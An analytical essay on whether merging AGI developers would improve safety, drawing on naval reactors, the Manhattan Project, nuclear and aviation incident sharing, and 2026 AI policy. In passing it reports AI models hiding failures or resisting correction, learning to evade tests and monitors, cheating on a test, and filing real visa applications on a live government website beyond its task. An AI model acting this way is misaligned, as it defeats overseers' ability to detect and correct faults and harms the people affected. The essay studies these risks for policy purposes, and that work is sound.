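The Navy created SUBSAFE only after it had lost Thresher and 15 other submarines. If the first serious AGI failure could be irreversible, Naval Reactors is a better model, because Rickover imposed strict standards before any American naval reactor had had an accident. But engineers already knew that a reactor could overheat or release radiation, so they could design against those dangers. AI developers lack comparable knowledge of how AGI could fail, so an AGI project might apply equally strict standards to the wrong danger.

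Some of the Navy's strengths do depend on unified control. Naval Reactors gives every operator the same training and records why it adopted each technical requirement. When a reactor wears out sooner than expected, the same organisation can change the next design. An AI company already has similar control over its own models, from training to withdrawal. A merger would extend that control to more models and could give everyone the same standards, but everyone would then rely on the same assumptions.

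These checks do not require a single developer. Two private shipyards build all the Navy's nuclear ships, and private companies make the main parts of the reactors. The Navy has power over these firms without having merged them, because it owns the finished ships and can refuse to certify them. The Aerospace Corporation similarly checks rockets from different manufacturers, and the separate companies that operate civilian nuclear plants review one another's work.

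A merged AGI project could adopt all of these checks, but its founders would have to write them into its rules. The director of Naval Reactors has a long term and a protected position because a president and Congress established them.

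## Would secrecy undo the benefit of shared information?

Pooled records and models help only if staff can see them, and a merged project would have strong reasons to keep most of its staff from doing so, because it would hold the country's most valuable AI secrets in one place. The usual protection is compartmentalization, which limits each worker to the information needed for their own task. This reduces what a spy can learn, but it also hides work from engineers who might have noticed mistakes in it.

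Suppose a flaw is visible only to someone who knows two particular facts, and managers divide the project's information at random among five equal compartments. A spy in one compartment gets a fifth of the secrets. But the two facts fall in the same compartment only one time in five, so people who see only one compartment would miss most such flaws. If spotting the flaw takes three facts, all three fall in the same compartment only one time in 25. Real managers would keep related work together, which would reduce the loss. Even so, the staff of a project with five sealed compartments might spot few more connections than the staff of five separate companies.

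### How tightly would a merged project restrict its staff?

Forethought expects a single project to have fewer security systems to defend, and more money and government help to defend them. But it might attract more serious attacks, and attract them before its defences were ready. A large enough project could also be easier to get into than several small ones, because it would have more employees and buildings.

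Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* that American investment in AI will achieve nothing if China can steal model weights or the main technical breakthroughs. The breakthroughs are harder to protect. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* reports that in 2023 a hacker with no known ties to a foreign government got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers designed their models.

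Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, explain the difference. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but its methods are also in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads, and a person can give away some of the best ones in a short conversation. Compartmentalization is therefore their main defence. They describe five levels of security, and the restrictions on staff increase with each level:

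| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Ordinary computer security |
| 2 | Opportunistic professional hackers | Teams share sensitive research only with people who need it |
| 3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees | Formal compartments with access lists, and monitoring of employees' behaviour |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | Encryption between compartments, strict travel rules and exit screening |
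| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Nobody works across the top compartments, and staff may have to live on site |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most leading developers may already take the measures at the first two levels, and could start on the third now. If so, developers in 2026 restrict sensitive research mostly through informal need-to-know rules. A national project that China was determined to steal from would probably aim for level 4 or 5, where the restrictions are likely to change how people work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think the level 5 ban on working across compartments is particularly difficult for AI research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

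They do not estimate how many mistakes such rules would hide, and only one of the 20 experts they consulted specialised in AI safety. Some of the measures could create new mistakes. A level 4 project might use canary traps, false information that managers plant to find out who is leaking, and a researcher might unknowingly rely on it. Other measures could help people find errors. Level 4 also includes compulsory holidays and rotation of duties, which are meant to expose misconduct but would also give someone new a chance to notice an honest mistake.

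### The danger at Oak Ridge

General Groves used compartmentalization throughout the Manhattan Project. According to the Nuclear Museum, nobody could travel between its sites without his permission, and workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the project enriched uranium, senior staff knew what they were separating but not exactly how a bomb would work. Most of their subordinates did not know what the work was for.

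Richard Feynman's memoir of working on the atomic bomb, *Los Alamos From Below*, describes how secrecy nearly caused an accident. Staff at Oak Ridge kept mismeasuring how enriched their uranium was, even with instructions from Los Alamos. Emilio Segrè, a Los Alamos physicist, insisted on going to see for himself. The Army objected because its policy was to keep everything Los Alamos knew in one place, but it eventually let him visit.

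Segrè saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium solution and asked whether they would handle enriched uranium the same way. They said they would, and were astonished when he asked whether it would explode.

The Army had considered the danger and dismissed it because it knew roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb needed, and the plant would never hold that much. But water slows neutrons, which makes them much better at splitting uranium-235. A chain reaction in a solution therefore needs far less uranium, perhaps a hundredth as much by Feynman's estimate. Radiation from such a reaction could have killed people nearby, though it would not have exploded like a bomb. Nobody saw this danger until Segrè's visit because the people who understood the physics were at Los Alamos and the people who knew how the uranium would be stored were at Oak Ridge.

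Oppenheimer asked Segrè to find every place where uranium would accumulate, while two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much would be safe. Feynman then inspected the plant and found that the problem was worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed boxes in one room but missed others on the far side of the same wall. The problem was fairly easy to fix by adding cadmium to the solutions to absorb neutrons and keeping the boxes farther apart.

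A colonel wanted Feynman to give the staff these rules without the reasons. Feynman answered that the staff could not follow the rules without understanding them, and that Los Alamos would not otherwise accept responsibility for the plant's safety. The colonel thought about it for five minutes and agreed. The staff then set up groups to do their own calculations and began redesigning the plant.

Feynman told this story some thirty years later and may have embellished it. But *Searching for a response* (2019), a paper about another part of his wartime work, also records that Oppenheimer sent him to Oak Ridge to prevent nuclear accidents. Oak Ridge had very little enriched uranium at the time, so the danger was mostly from the larger amounts it would have later. The project found the problem early enough to fix it, but only because Segrè had gone there for another reason.

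Secrecy also slowed work at Los Alamos. A group of Army technicians had completed three problems in nine months on punched-card calculating machines, without knowing what the numbers meant. Feynman got permission to tell them, and they then completed nine problems in three months, which is nine times as fast. The speedup also came partly from Feynman replacing a distracted manager and the group running several problems at once.

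The technicians also found a quicker way to correct errors than starting again. A wrong number on one card affected only a few neighbouring cards in each cycle, so they recalculated about ten cards around the error while the full deck of 50 kept running, then swapped in the corrected ones.

### An open meeting behind a fence

Oppenheimer insisted that scientists at Los Alamos needed to discuss their work. Thorpe and Shapin's *Who Was Oppenheimer?* describes a weekly Colloquium for all scientifically qualified staff, who heard reports from different parts of the laboratory and had a duty to suggest improvements outside their own fields. The Colloquium also reassured scientists who feared that military-style organisation would slow the project and damage morale.

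A merged AGI project could copy this arrangement, with a strict boundary around the site and few barriers inside it. But the boundary would have to include everyone who handles the dangerous technology. The Colloquium did not help Oak Ridge, which was outside the fence.

Openness also helps spies who are already inside. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union secrets about the bomb. He was senior enough to attend the Colloquium, though it is hard to know how much of what he passed on came from there rather than from his own work. Compartments would not have stopped every leak. David Greenglass, an Army machinist, gave Soviet agents sketches of bomb parts from his own workshop.

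According to *The atomic bomb* (2026), security breaches in the Manhattan Project contributed to the nuclear rivalry after the war. Supporters of a closed AGI project can reasonably argue that avoiding a similar rivalry would be worth a few undetected mistakes. That argument is weaker if one of those mistakes could be irreversible.

### Two designs for closed AI research

The AI Futures Project has described two ways of closing off AI research. It meant them for several companies working under a US-China agreement, with auditors from both countries, but a single project could use either one.

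In filtered transparency, nearly all research takes place inside a physical boundary that contains the researchers, their computers and the auditors. Information can enter freely. The auditors' redacted reports can leave, and so can the weights, which go to separate data centres that serve customers. Researchers can also come and go, taking what they remember with them.

Under algorithmic security, researchers and auditors stay on site and cannot send information out, though the weights still go to the data centres that serve customers. A government would have to rely almost completely on its auditors, because outsiders would know too little to supervise the research.

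The AI Futures Project estimated how much of the progress in algorithms would leak to others under each design, and under full openness:

| Design | Who could check the research | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Full openness | Anyone | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | People inside, plus readers of the auditors' reports | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Only people inside | 14% |

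These are very rough guesses, and the group says its members are not security experts. If the guesses are about right, a boundary would prevent less than a third of the leaks unless the project also confined its staff. Suppose a project's algorithms become three times as efficient in a year, about the historical rate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. If efficiency gains multiply together and a rival learns only from leaks, the rival's algorithms would become 2.1 times as efficient under full openness, 1.7 times under filtered transparency and 1.2 times under algorithmic security.

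Neither design requires researchers inside the boundary to keep information from each other, so they could still compare every model and incident. But they would lose most of the outsiders who might question their conclusions. The AI Futures Project prefers full openness because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects using leaked algorithms.

### The case against training AGI in secret

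Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, argued against secrecy in the group's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He guesses that companies typically announce a new capability three to nine months after they first achieve it. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to wait longer, because they will fear a public backlash, faster competition and being shut down. Meanwhile, they could use the AGI to build much more powerful systems.

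In that case, only a few dozen people might be responsible for checking whether the system was aligned. An equally small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. The White House would hesitate to consult many outside experts, because any of them could leak.

Kokotajlo distinguishes ordinary alignment failures from those that lead a system to hide the failure or prevent people from fixing it. Once a system is more capable than its developers and has broad access to their computers, a single failure of the second kind could be catastrophic. He thinks the most likely result of secret development is a misaligned system that its developers believe is aligned.

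He would have developers report what their best internal models can do, publish their reasons for believing the models are safe, and let employees criticise those reasons in public without prior approval. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to models the developer was still using only internally, but the weights would not be published.

Having many outside reviewers could make a large difference. Suppose each of 30 insiders has a 1 in 100 chance of noticing a hidden flaw, and each of 10,000 outsiders has a 1 in 1,000 chance. If the chances are independent, the insiders have a 26 percent chance of finding the flaw, and the outsiders are almost certain to find it. But this calculation is optimistic, since outsiders often share the same blind spots, and none of them would find a flaw that can be detected only with access to the training records.

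Kokotajlo used to think openness would make the race worse. He changed his mind because he now expects rivals to race about as hard as they can anyway, and Chinese spies to find out what is happening. He points out that the Manhattan Project kept its work secret from Congress but failed to keep it secret from Stalin.

The main objection is that disclosure would still speed up rivals who are worse at spying than the Soviet Union was. Published results could show other American companies which research direction works and help them raise money to pursue it. If those companies had access to the project's model, they could also train their own models on its answers. Careless developers might gain the most. One reply is that investors and people in the industry already have a good idea of what the leading companies are doing, so secrecy mostly keeps the public and outside scientists from responding.

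The objection that publishing helps competitors is weaker if the American companies have merged, because no domestic competitor remains. Foreign developers could still learn from what the project published, so the disagreement is about how much publication would add to what they could steal. A merged project would therefore have less reason for secrecy than a company with close rivals, but officials who had created it to beat China would probably want more secrecy.

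### Which secrets can a project keep cheaply?

A project does not have to treat all its information alike. Some secrets are worth a lot to a thief but matter little to people looking for errors:

| Information | What a thief gains | What people checking the work lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A working model | Little, if they can examine the model on the project's own computers |
| Training methods | Help in building many models | The means to find out where a flaw came from |
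| Failures | Clues about what does not work | The chance to look for the same fault elsewhere |
| Safety test results | Some idea of what the model can do | The evidence they need to dispute a claim that it is safe |

Weights are the easiest secret to guard without hiding errors. A project can let investigators run experiments on a model, including on its internal activity, without letting them take a copy. It can also limit how quickly data leaves its computers. At one megabyte a second, a 10-terabyte file of weights would take about 116 days to transfer, while a 50-kilobyte description of a training method would take a twentieth of a second.

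Methods are the difficult case, because thieves and investigators both want them. A project might hide the details that make training cheaper while telling all its safety staff what it rewarded a model for and what its graders could see. But investigators sometimes need the details a project would hide. When OpenAI withheld the scale of its training, an outside reviewer could not tell whether accidentally grading the model's reasoning had done serious harm.

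Failures and safety results are the information the project should share most widely. An account of how a model cheated on a test usually does little to help a competitor build a better one, though it could help an attacker if the flaw were still unfixed. The project could tell its own staff immediately and tell outsiders once the flaw is fixed. If every failure had to be made public, developers might avoid tests that could embarrass them, so they may report more honestly if some details stay inside the project.

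*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) recounts that computer-security researchers have argued for decades against protecting a system by keeping its workings secret. Their reasoning supports openness about most safeguards, but an AI model may learn to get past tests or a monitor if its training data includes the exact tests or how the monitor works. The project could hide those details from the model and the people training it, and still show them to independent reviewers.

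Some people also need access to every compartment. Segrè recognised the danger at Oak Ridge because he crossed a boundary against Army policy. An AGI project could give a small team of investigators permanent permission to cross such boundaries. If each person with full access had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking secrets in a given year, a team of 20 would have a 2 percent chance of at least one leak, while 2,000 staff would have an 86 percent chance. But the small team would also notice fewer errors than 2,000 staff with the same access.

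An AI system could read far more than 20 people can and tell each compartment only about the problems that affected it. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal AI tools might reveal restricted information to people without permission to see it. The system would also need access to all the project's secrets, which would be dangerous if the system were misaligned.

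## Could separate developers get the same benefits without merging?

American nuclear operators have learned from one another's failures for decades while remaining separate companies, and so have American airlines. If AI developers could do the same, supporters of a merger would have to show that merging works better than the best system for sharing lessons between separate developers. That is harder than showing that it works better than an unrestrained race.

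### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, and cooling water began to escape. Misleading instrument readings led the operators to cut back the emergency water supply. The reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power, and they closed off the leak in time. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, wanted to send its other customers a warning, but the company never sent one. In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where another Babcock & Wilcox reactor was running at nearly full power. The operators made the same mistake, and about half the core melted.

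The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. Members report equipment failures and near misses, and INPO works out which of them could happen elsewhere and tells the other plants what to change. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other companies' plants visits each plant to observe how it operates. INPO then grades the plant from 1 to 5 and shares the grades with all the chief executives at a private meeting.

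Companies had strong reasons to take part. The scholar Joseph Rees called them "hostages of each other", because another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public and the government against all of them. The mutual company that insures the plants requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission can also close an unsafe plant, and INPO has sometimes needed that threat. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. Its criticism helped to force out the company's leaders only after the commission shut the plant in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty.

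In the early 1980s, a typical American reactor shut itself down automatically about seven times a year. The chief executive of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) testified in 2010 that the typical number had fallen to zero. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the regulator tightened its rules and operators gained experience over the same period. INPO and the regulator also both missed a dangerous fault at the Davis-Besse plant. Leaking acid ate a hole in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the cooling water, and nobody noticed until 2002.

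Some of INPO's advantages would be hard to reproduce in AI. Most utilities had local monopolies when they founded it, so they lost no customers by helping one another. Automatic shutdowns also cost them money, so safer plants were usually more profitable. AI developers compete for the same customers, and a long safety test delays their revenue.

### Airlines that compete for passengers but share their mistakes

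Airlines are a closer comparison because they do compete. In December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood their clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood their clearance in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

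Since 1976, pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes the names before it shares the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which does regulate them, generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days. In 2007, the FAA and the industry began combining flight data and staff reports from many airlines. Each airline can compare itself with the industry average but cannot look up a named competitor, and the FAA does not use the pooled data to punish companies.

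The Commercial Aviation Safety Team decides which safety changes to make. Airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies formed it in 1997, after two major crashes in 1996, to cut the risk of death on US commercial flights by 80 percent in ten years. Its members study accidents, estimate how much each remedy would reduce the risk and what it would cost, and agree to adopt the best ones. An early priority was equipment that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. Most changes are voluntary, though the FAA can make them compulsory.

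The risk fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008. The FAA credits the team's work along with new aircraft, new rules and other measures, so the team's share is unknown. US airlines then went almost 16 years without a major fatal crash, until an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. Investigators then found that the FAA had records of more than 15,000 occasions in about three years when helicopters and airliners had come too close near that airport, but had not acted on the pattern. Anthropic similarly overlooked the January 2026 break-in in its own records.

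Airlines can share this information partly because it is of little use for selling tickets. An AI company's safety records are more sensitive because they often reveal how it trains its models. AI developers would therefore need stronger pressure to share, or better protection for their secrets, than airlines do.

### What AI developers share now

The industry already has a body for this, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement does not create inspection teams or grades like INPO's.

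*OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had been working on safety with its two main rivals for several weeks. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, did not expect to need an antitrust exemption and pointed out that airlines may already exchange sensitive information for safety reasons. The Obama administration had clarified that companies may share information to defend themselves against cyberattacks, and some experts think AI safety work could fall under the same guidance. Agreeing to slow down is legally riskier than exchanging incident reports, and subscribers have already sued four developers over an alleged slowdown agreement.

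Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill in July to exempt some safety cooperation from antitrust law. But Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller AI company Cohere, accused the market leaders of wanting to write the rules for everyone else. Gomez has a commercial interest in saying so, but the worry is reasonable. INPO largely avoids this problem because every nuclear operator is a member. Three leading developers that controlled a safety body would have more opportunity to design standards that only they could afford to meet.

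#### Evaluators who work inside a company

Embedded evaluators are AI's closest equivalent to INPO's visiting teams. An evaluator with employee-level access should be able to read internal documents and training records, study unreleased models and ask staff open-ended questions. METR could not ask such questions in its earlier assessment of four companies. OpenAI's agreements with its assessors appear to allow less access than Anthropic's arrangement with METR.

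INPO's teams also carry lessons from one plant to the next. An evaluator who finds a flaw at one AI company cannot warn another unless the contract allows it. Developers could get most of the benefit of a merged archive by letting the same evaluators work at every company, compare their records and warn every company about a shared fault. The evaluators would need to keep each company's methods secret, and they would become an obvious target for spies. Like INPO at Peach Bottom, they would also need someone to turn to if a company ignored them.

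#### The White House Accord

The White House Accord is mostly about checks within each company. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- The company monitors each model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and tries to ensure that it does not hack other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
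- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- A committee of independent board members receives reports from everyone involved and oversees the repairs.

This would give more people inside a company the job of finding mistakes. But an outside auditor who visited occasionally could satisfy the third layer, so it is weaker than embedding. None of the four layers requires a company to tell its competitors about an incident, although the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the signatories wrote that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" and that they had already adopted several of the measures.

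The accord creates no legal duties, though Basu notes that it refers vaguely to possible future laws.

#### Which reports are compulsory?

In October Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but it found the real one when the practice form failed to load. The department processed none of the applications. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force then said developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

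At its first formal meeting, the Force asked Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to design a reporting process. It also commissioned a report on the risks of AI in cybersecurity, biosecurity and model control, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). The next day, three federal agencies published practices for handling incidents during training, but these are voluntary. The Force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as quoted in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

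The Force has also urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. This resembles the FAA's leniency towards pilots who report their own mistakes. Such a waiver might encourage honesty, but it matters more to a company that would otherwise expect a penalty.

Despite the Force's demand, companies still chose how, when and what to report as of November 30, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). In September, for example, OpenAI published its own framework for reporting misalignment, along with six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). If every company sets its own threshold, nobody can tell whether the company with the most reports has the worst models or the most honest staff.

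Some governments, including California and the European Union, require incident reports. California's law mostly covers incidents that involve death, injury or a materially greater risk of catastrophe. State officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet that threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI notified the EU, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. Learning about near misses and investigating them thoroughly, two of the main benefits of a merged archive, therefore still depend on what companies volunteer.

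Congress could change this. Thallam (2026) argues in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* that long-established cybersecurity standards could have prevented the faulty test environments that led to the year's break-ins, and suggests a federal reporting system. That explanation fits Irregular's configuration errors better than the Hugging Face attack. Amodei wants a broader law requiring risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on speed. He also welcomes a new hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents. Merging American companies would not by itself provide information about Chinese models.

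### Opening nearly all research

The AI Futures Project has proposed a much more radical way to keep companies separate. Its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* describes an agreement between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo explains the plan's four principles in an interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). They are to buy time, make research transparent, spread AI widely, and make the progress reversible if the deal collapses. Each country would regulate its own companies and check on the others, without a single world regulator.

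Under the plan's "total research transparency", companies would do frontier research in special data centres that they still owned. American and Chinese monitors would make sure the records were complete. The weights, some of the training data and a few other sensitive details would stay locked inside. Nearly everything else, including code, experiments and the AI systems' written reasoning, would be open to anyone who asked. A limit on outgoing data would stop people from copying the weights, and those requesting data would bid for a share of that limit.

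Outsiders could also rent computing power inside these data centres and run experiments on partly trained models, on the same terms as the companies' own researchers. An academic who suspected that a grader had seen a model's reasoning could check the training code and repeat part of the run. A merged project would give its staff similar access, but this plan would extend that access to outsiders, who have less reason to protect the developer.

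#### How openness could weaken the race

Companies race partly because a secret method gives them an advantage. Suppose a new training method costs $500 million to develop and earns its owner an extra $100 million a month until competitors copy it. If copying takes a year, the owner makes a $700 million profit. If competitors can read the code and catch up in two months, the owner loses $300 million and would have done better to wait.

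The plan applies this to models that reason in a form people cannot read. Many researchers think such models would be harder to monitor, but each company has a reason to develop them in case a competitor does so first. With open research, a company could see that no competitor was developing them. If it developed them anyway, it would make its own models harder to monitor for an advantage that its competitors could soon copy.

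But openness alone could make a race worse. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, with public capabilities and full enmity between teams, the risk of disaster would rise from 70 to 90 percent if sharing methods cut the leading team's advantage from 0.3 to 0.1. Companies could still compete by buying more chips. Plan A therefore combines openness with limits on the speed of progress, and the open records make it harder to break those limits unnoticed.

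Enforcing the limits looks technically possible. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99 percent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could require companies to declare. He thinks the monitoring equipment would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

#### Lost property, leaked methods and political resistance

Total transparency would destroy much of the value of the leading companies' trade secrets. Its proponents expect it to reduce the companies' profits dramatically in the short run, and critics compare it to expropriation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that the government may owe compensation for disclosing secrets it had promised to keep. But the court allowed disclosure where a company had submitted its data to get permission to sell a pesticide,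 knowing that the government might publish it. Congress might therefore find it easier to make openness a condition of future training runs than to force companies to publish methods they already have.

Published methods would also reach people outside the agreement, and the plan's guess is that about two thirds of algorithmic progress would leak. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post feared that researchers might publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, in which case limits on large data centres would no longer help. The commenter wanted nearly the opposite policy, with security clearances for researchers and criminal penalties for spreading advanced methods.

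One author replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI systems were safe. The plan protects against leaks mainly by slowing the discovery of new algorithms. That would help with methods nobody has found yet, but if someone made a breakthrough despite the limits and published it, the publication could not be reversed. Another commenter also saw a problem with secrecy. If only the American and Chinese governments knew of an extremely efficient algorithm, each could run it without the other finding out.

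Plan A estimates only a 5 to 20 percent chance that it or something similar will happen, and predicts opposition from the leading companies and much of the US executive branch. A critic says the plan describes in detail how the two countries would watch each other, but not how they would settle disagreements about which training practices to forbid. Governments may be unwilling to make their economies vulnerable to a rival without knowing how such disputes would be settled.

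Milder versions of Plan A would be easier to adopt. The authors say the rest of the plan could still work if only researchers and auditors inside a secure boundary saw the details. But companies could then profit from secret methods again, so they would have more reason to race and to persuade auditors that a risky method was harmless.

### One pretraining body with competing companies around it

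Davidson and Hadshar's narrower proposal would merge only the first stage of development. A single body would pretrain the models and assess them for catastrophic risks. It would also do any further training needed to run those tests or to make AI agents for its own research, but would have to leave everything else to others. At least half a dozen companies would adapt the models, build products, sell access and test whether each product was safe for its purpose.

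No other Western organisation could increase the computing power used in pretraining, so Western developers would stop racing to do so. The body could not charge monopoly prices or sell AI services to the public. Its customers would have reasons to complain about a bad model, which the staff of a fully merged project might lack. If each of five companies independently had a 20 percent chance of noticing a flaw in the pretrained base, the chance that at least one would notice it would be 67 percent.

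However, all five companies would build on the same base model, so none would have an independently pretrained model for comparison. They would still compete on products, but they would give up variety in pretraining, the stage where a hidden flaw could spread furthest.

The boundary between the two stages would also be hard to enforce. Later training can greatly improve a model's abilities, especially when developers reward it for completing long tasks. If the companies could do unlimited later training, they could race on that instead of pretraining. If the body had to approve every large run, it would control much more than pretraining. It would also have the most capable research agents, so it would need embedded evaluators and incident reporting at least as much as companies do now.

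### What only a merger supplies

The alternatives differ most in how much authority they give to someone outside the companies:

| Benefit | Shared reports and embedded evaluators | Open research with a common speed limit | One pretraining body | Full merger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less racing | Little change | Large reduction if governments enforce the limit | No domestic race in pretraining, but one may continue in later training | No race among the merged companies |
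| Time for slow checks | Little, unless a law adds waiting periods | Possibly years, if China takes part | Limited by the lead over foreign rivals | Limited by the lead over foreign rivals |
| Experts on one problem | Visits and joint studies | Anyone can contribute, but nobody can direct them all | One team for pretraining and several for later work | One director can assign everyone |
| Models and records to compare | Whatever the companies allow | Nearly all research records | One base and several adapted versions | Everything, if internal secrecy permits |
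| Power to stop | Each company decides for itself | Governments must agree and enforce | One order stops new base models | One order stops all the project's work |

In Gan's model, a common speed rule for separate companies reduces racing and gains time without a merger, and an agreement that included China could gain even more time. Both would depend on enforcement, which neither the Accord nor the Force currently provides.

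The power to stop every developer does not require common ownership either. On September 11, 2001, the FAA ordered every civilian aircraft over the United States to land, and about 4,500 did so within a few hours. The government owned none of the airlines, but it had the legal authority to give the order and could see on radar who had obeyed. A government with equivalent authority over AI, and monitors in the data centres, could stop every domestic training run. Without that authority and monitoring, a merged project could stop more reliably than separate developers could, because its director would not have to find out whether a competitor was secretly continuing.

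Only a merger would let one person move researchers and chips between the former competitors. Oppenheimer had that kind of authority at Los Alamos, and when the plutonium gun design failed, he reorganised the laboratory in two weeks. A regulator can make Google report a flaw, but it cannot ordinarily send Google's best researchers to help Anthropic fix the same flaw. Companies could lend each other staff voluntarily, but they would be least willing when the work might help a competitor most.

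A merger could also give a large research staff full access to every company's methods without publishing them. Evaluators embedded at all the companies could see much of the same material, but there would be far fewer of them, and they could recommend repairs but not make them. Open research would bring in many more investigators, but it would also help foreign developers and anyone else outside the agreement. A merged project could therefore have an advantage when a flaw takes hundreds of specialists and several companies' secrets to understand, provided its security rules let those specialists talk to one another.
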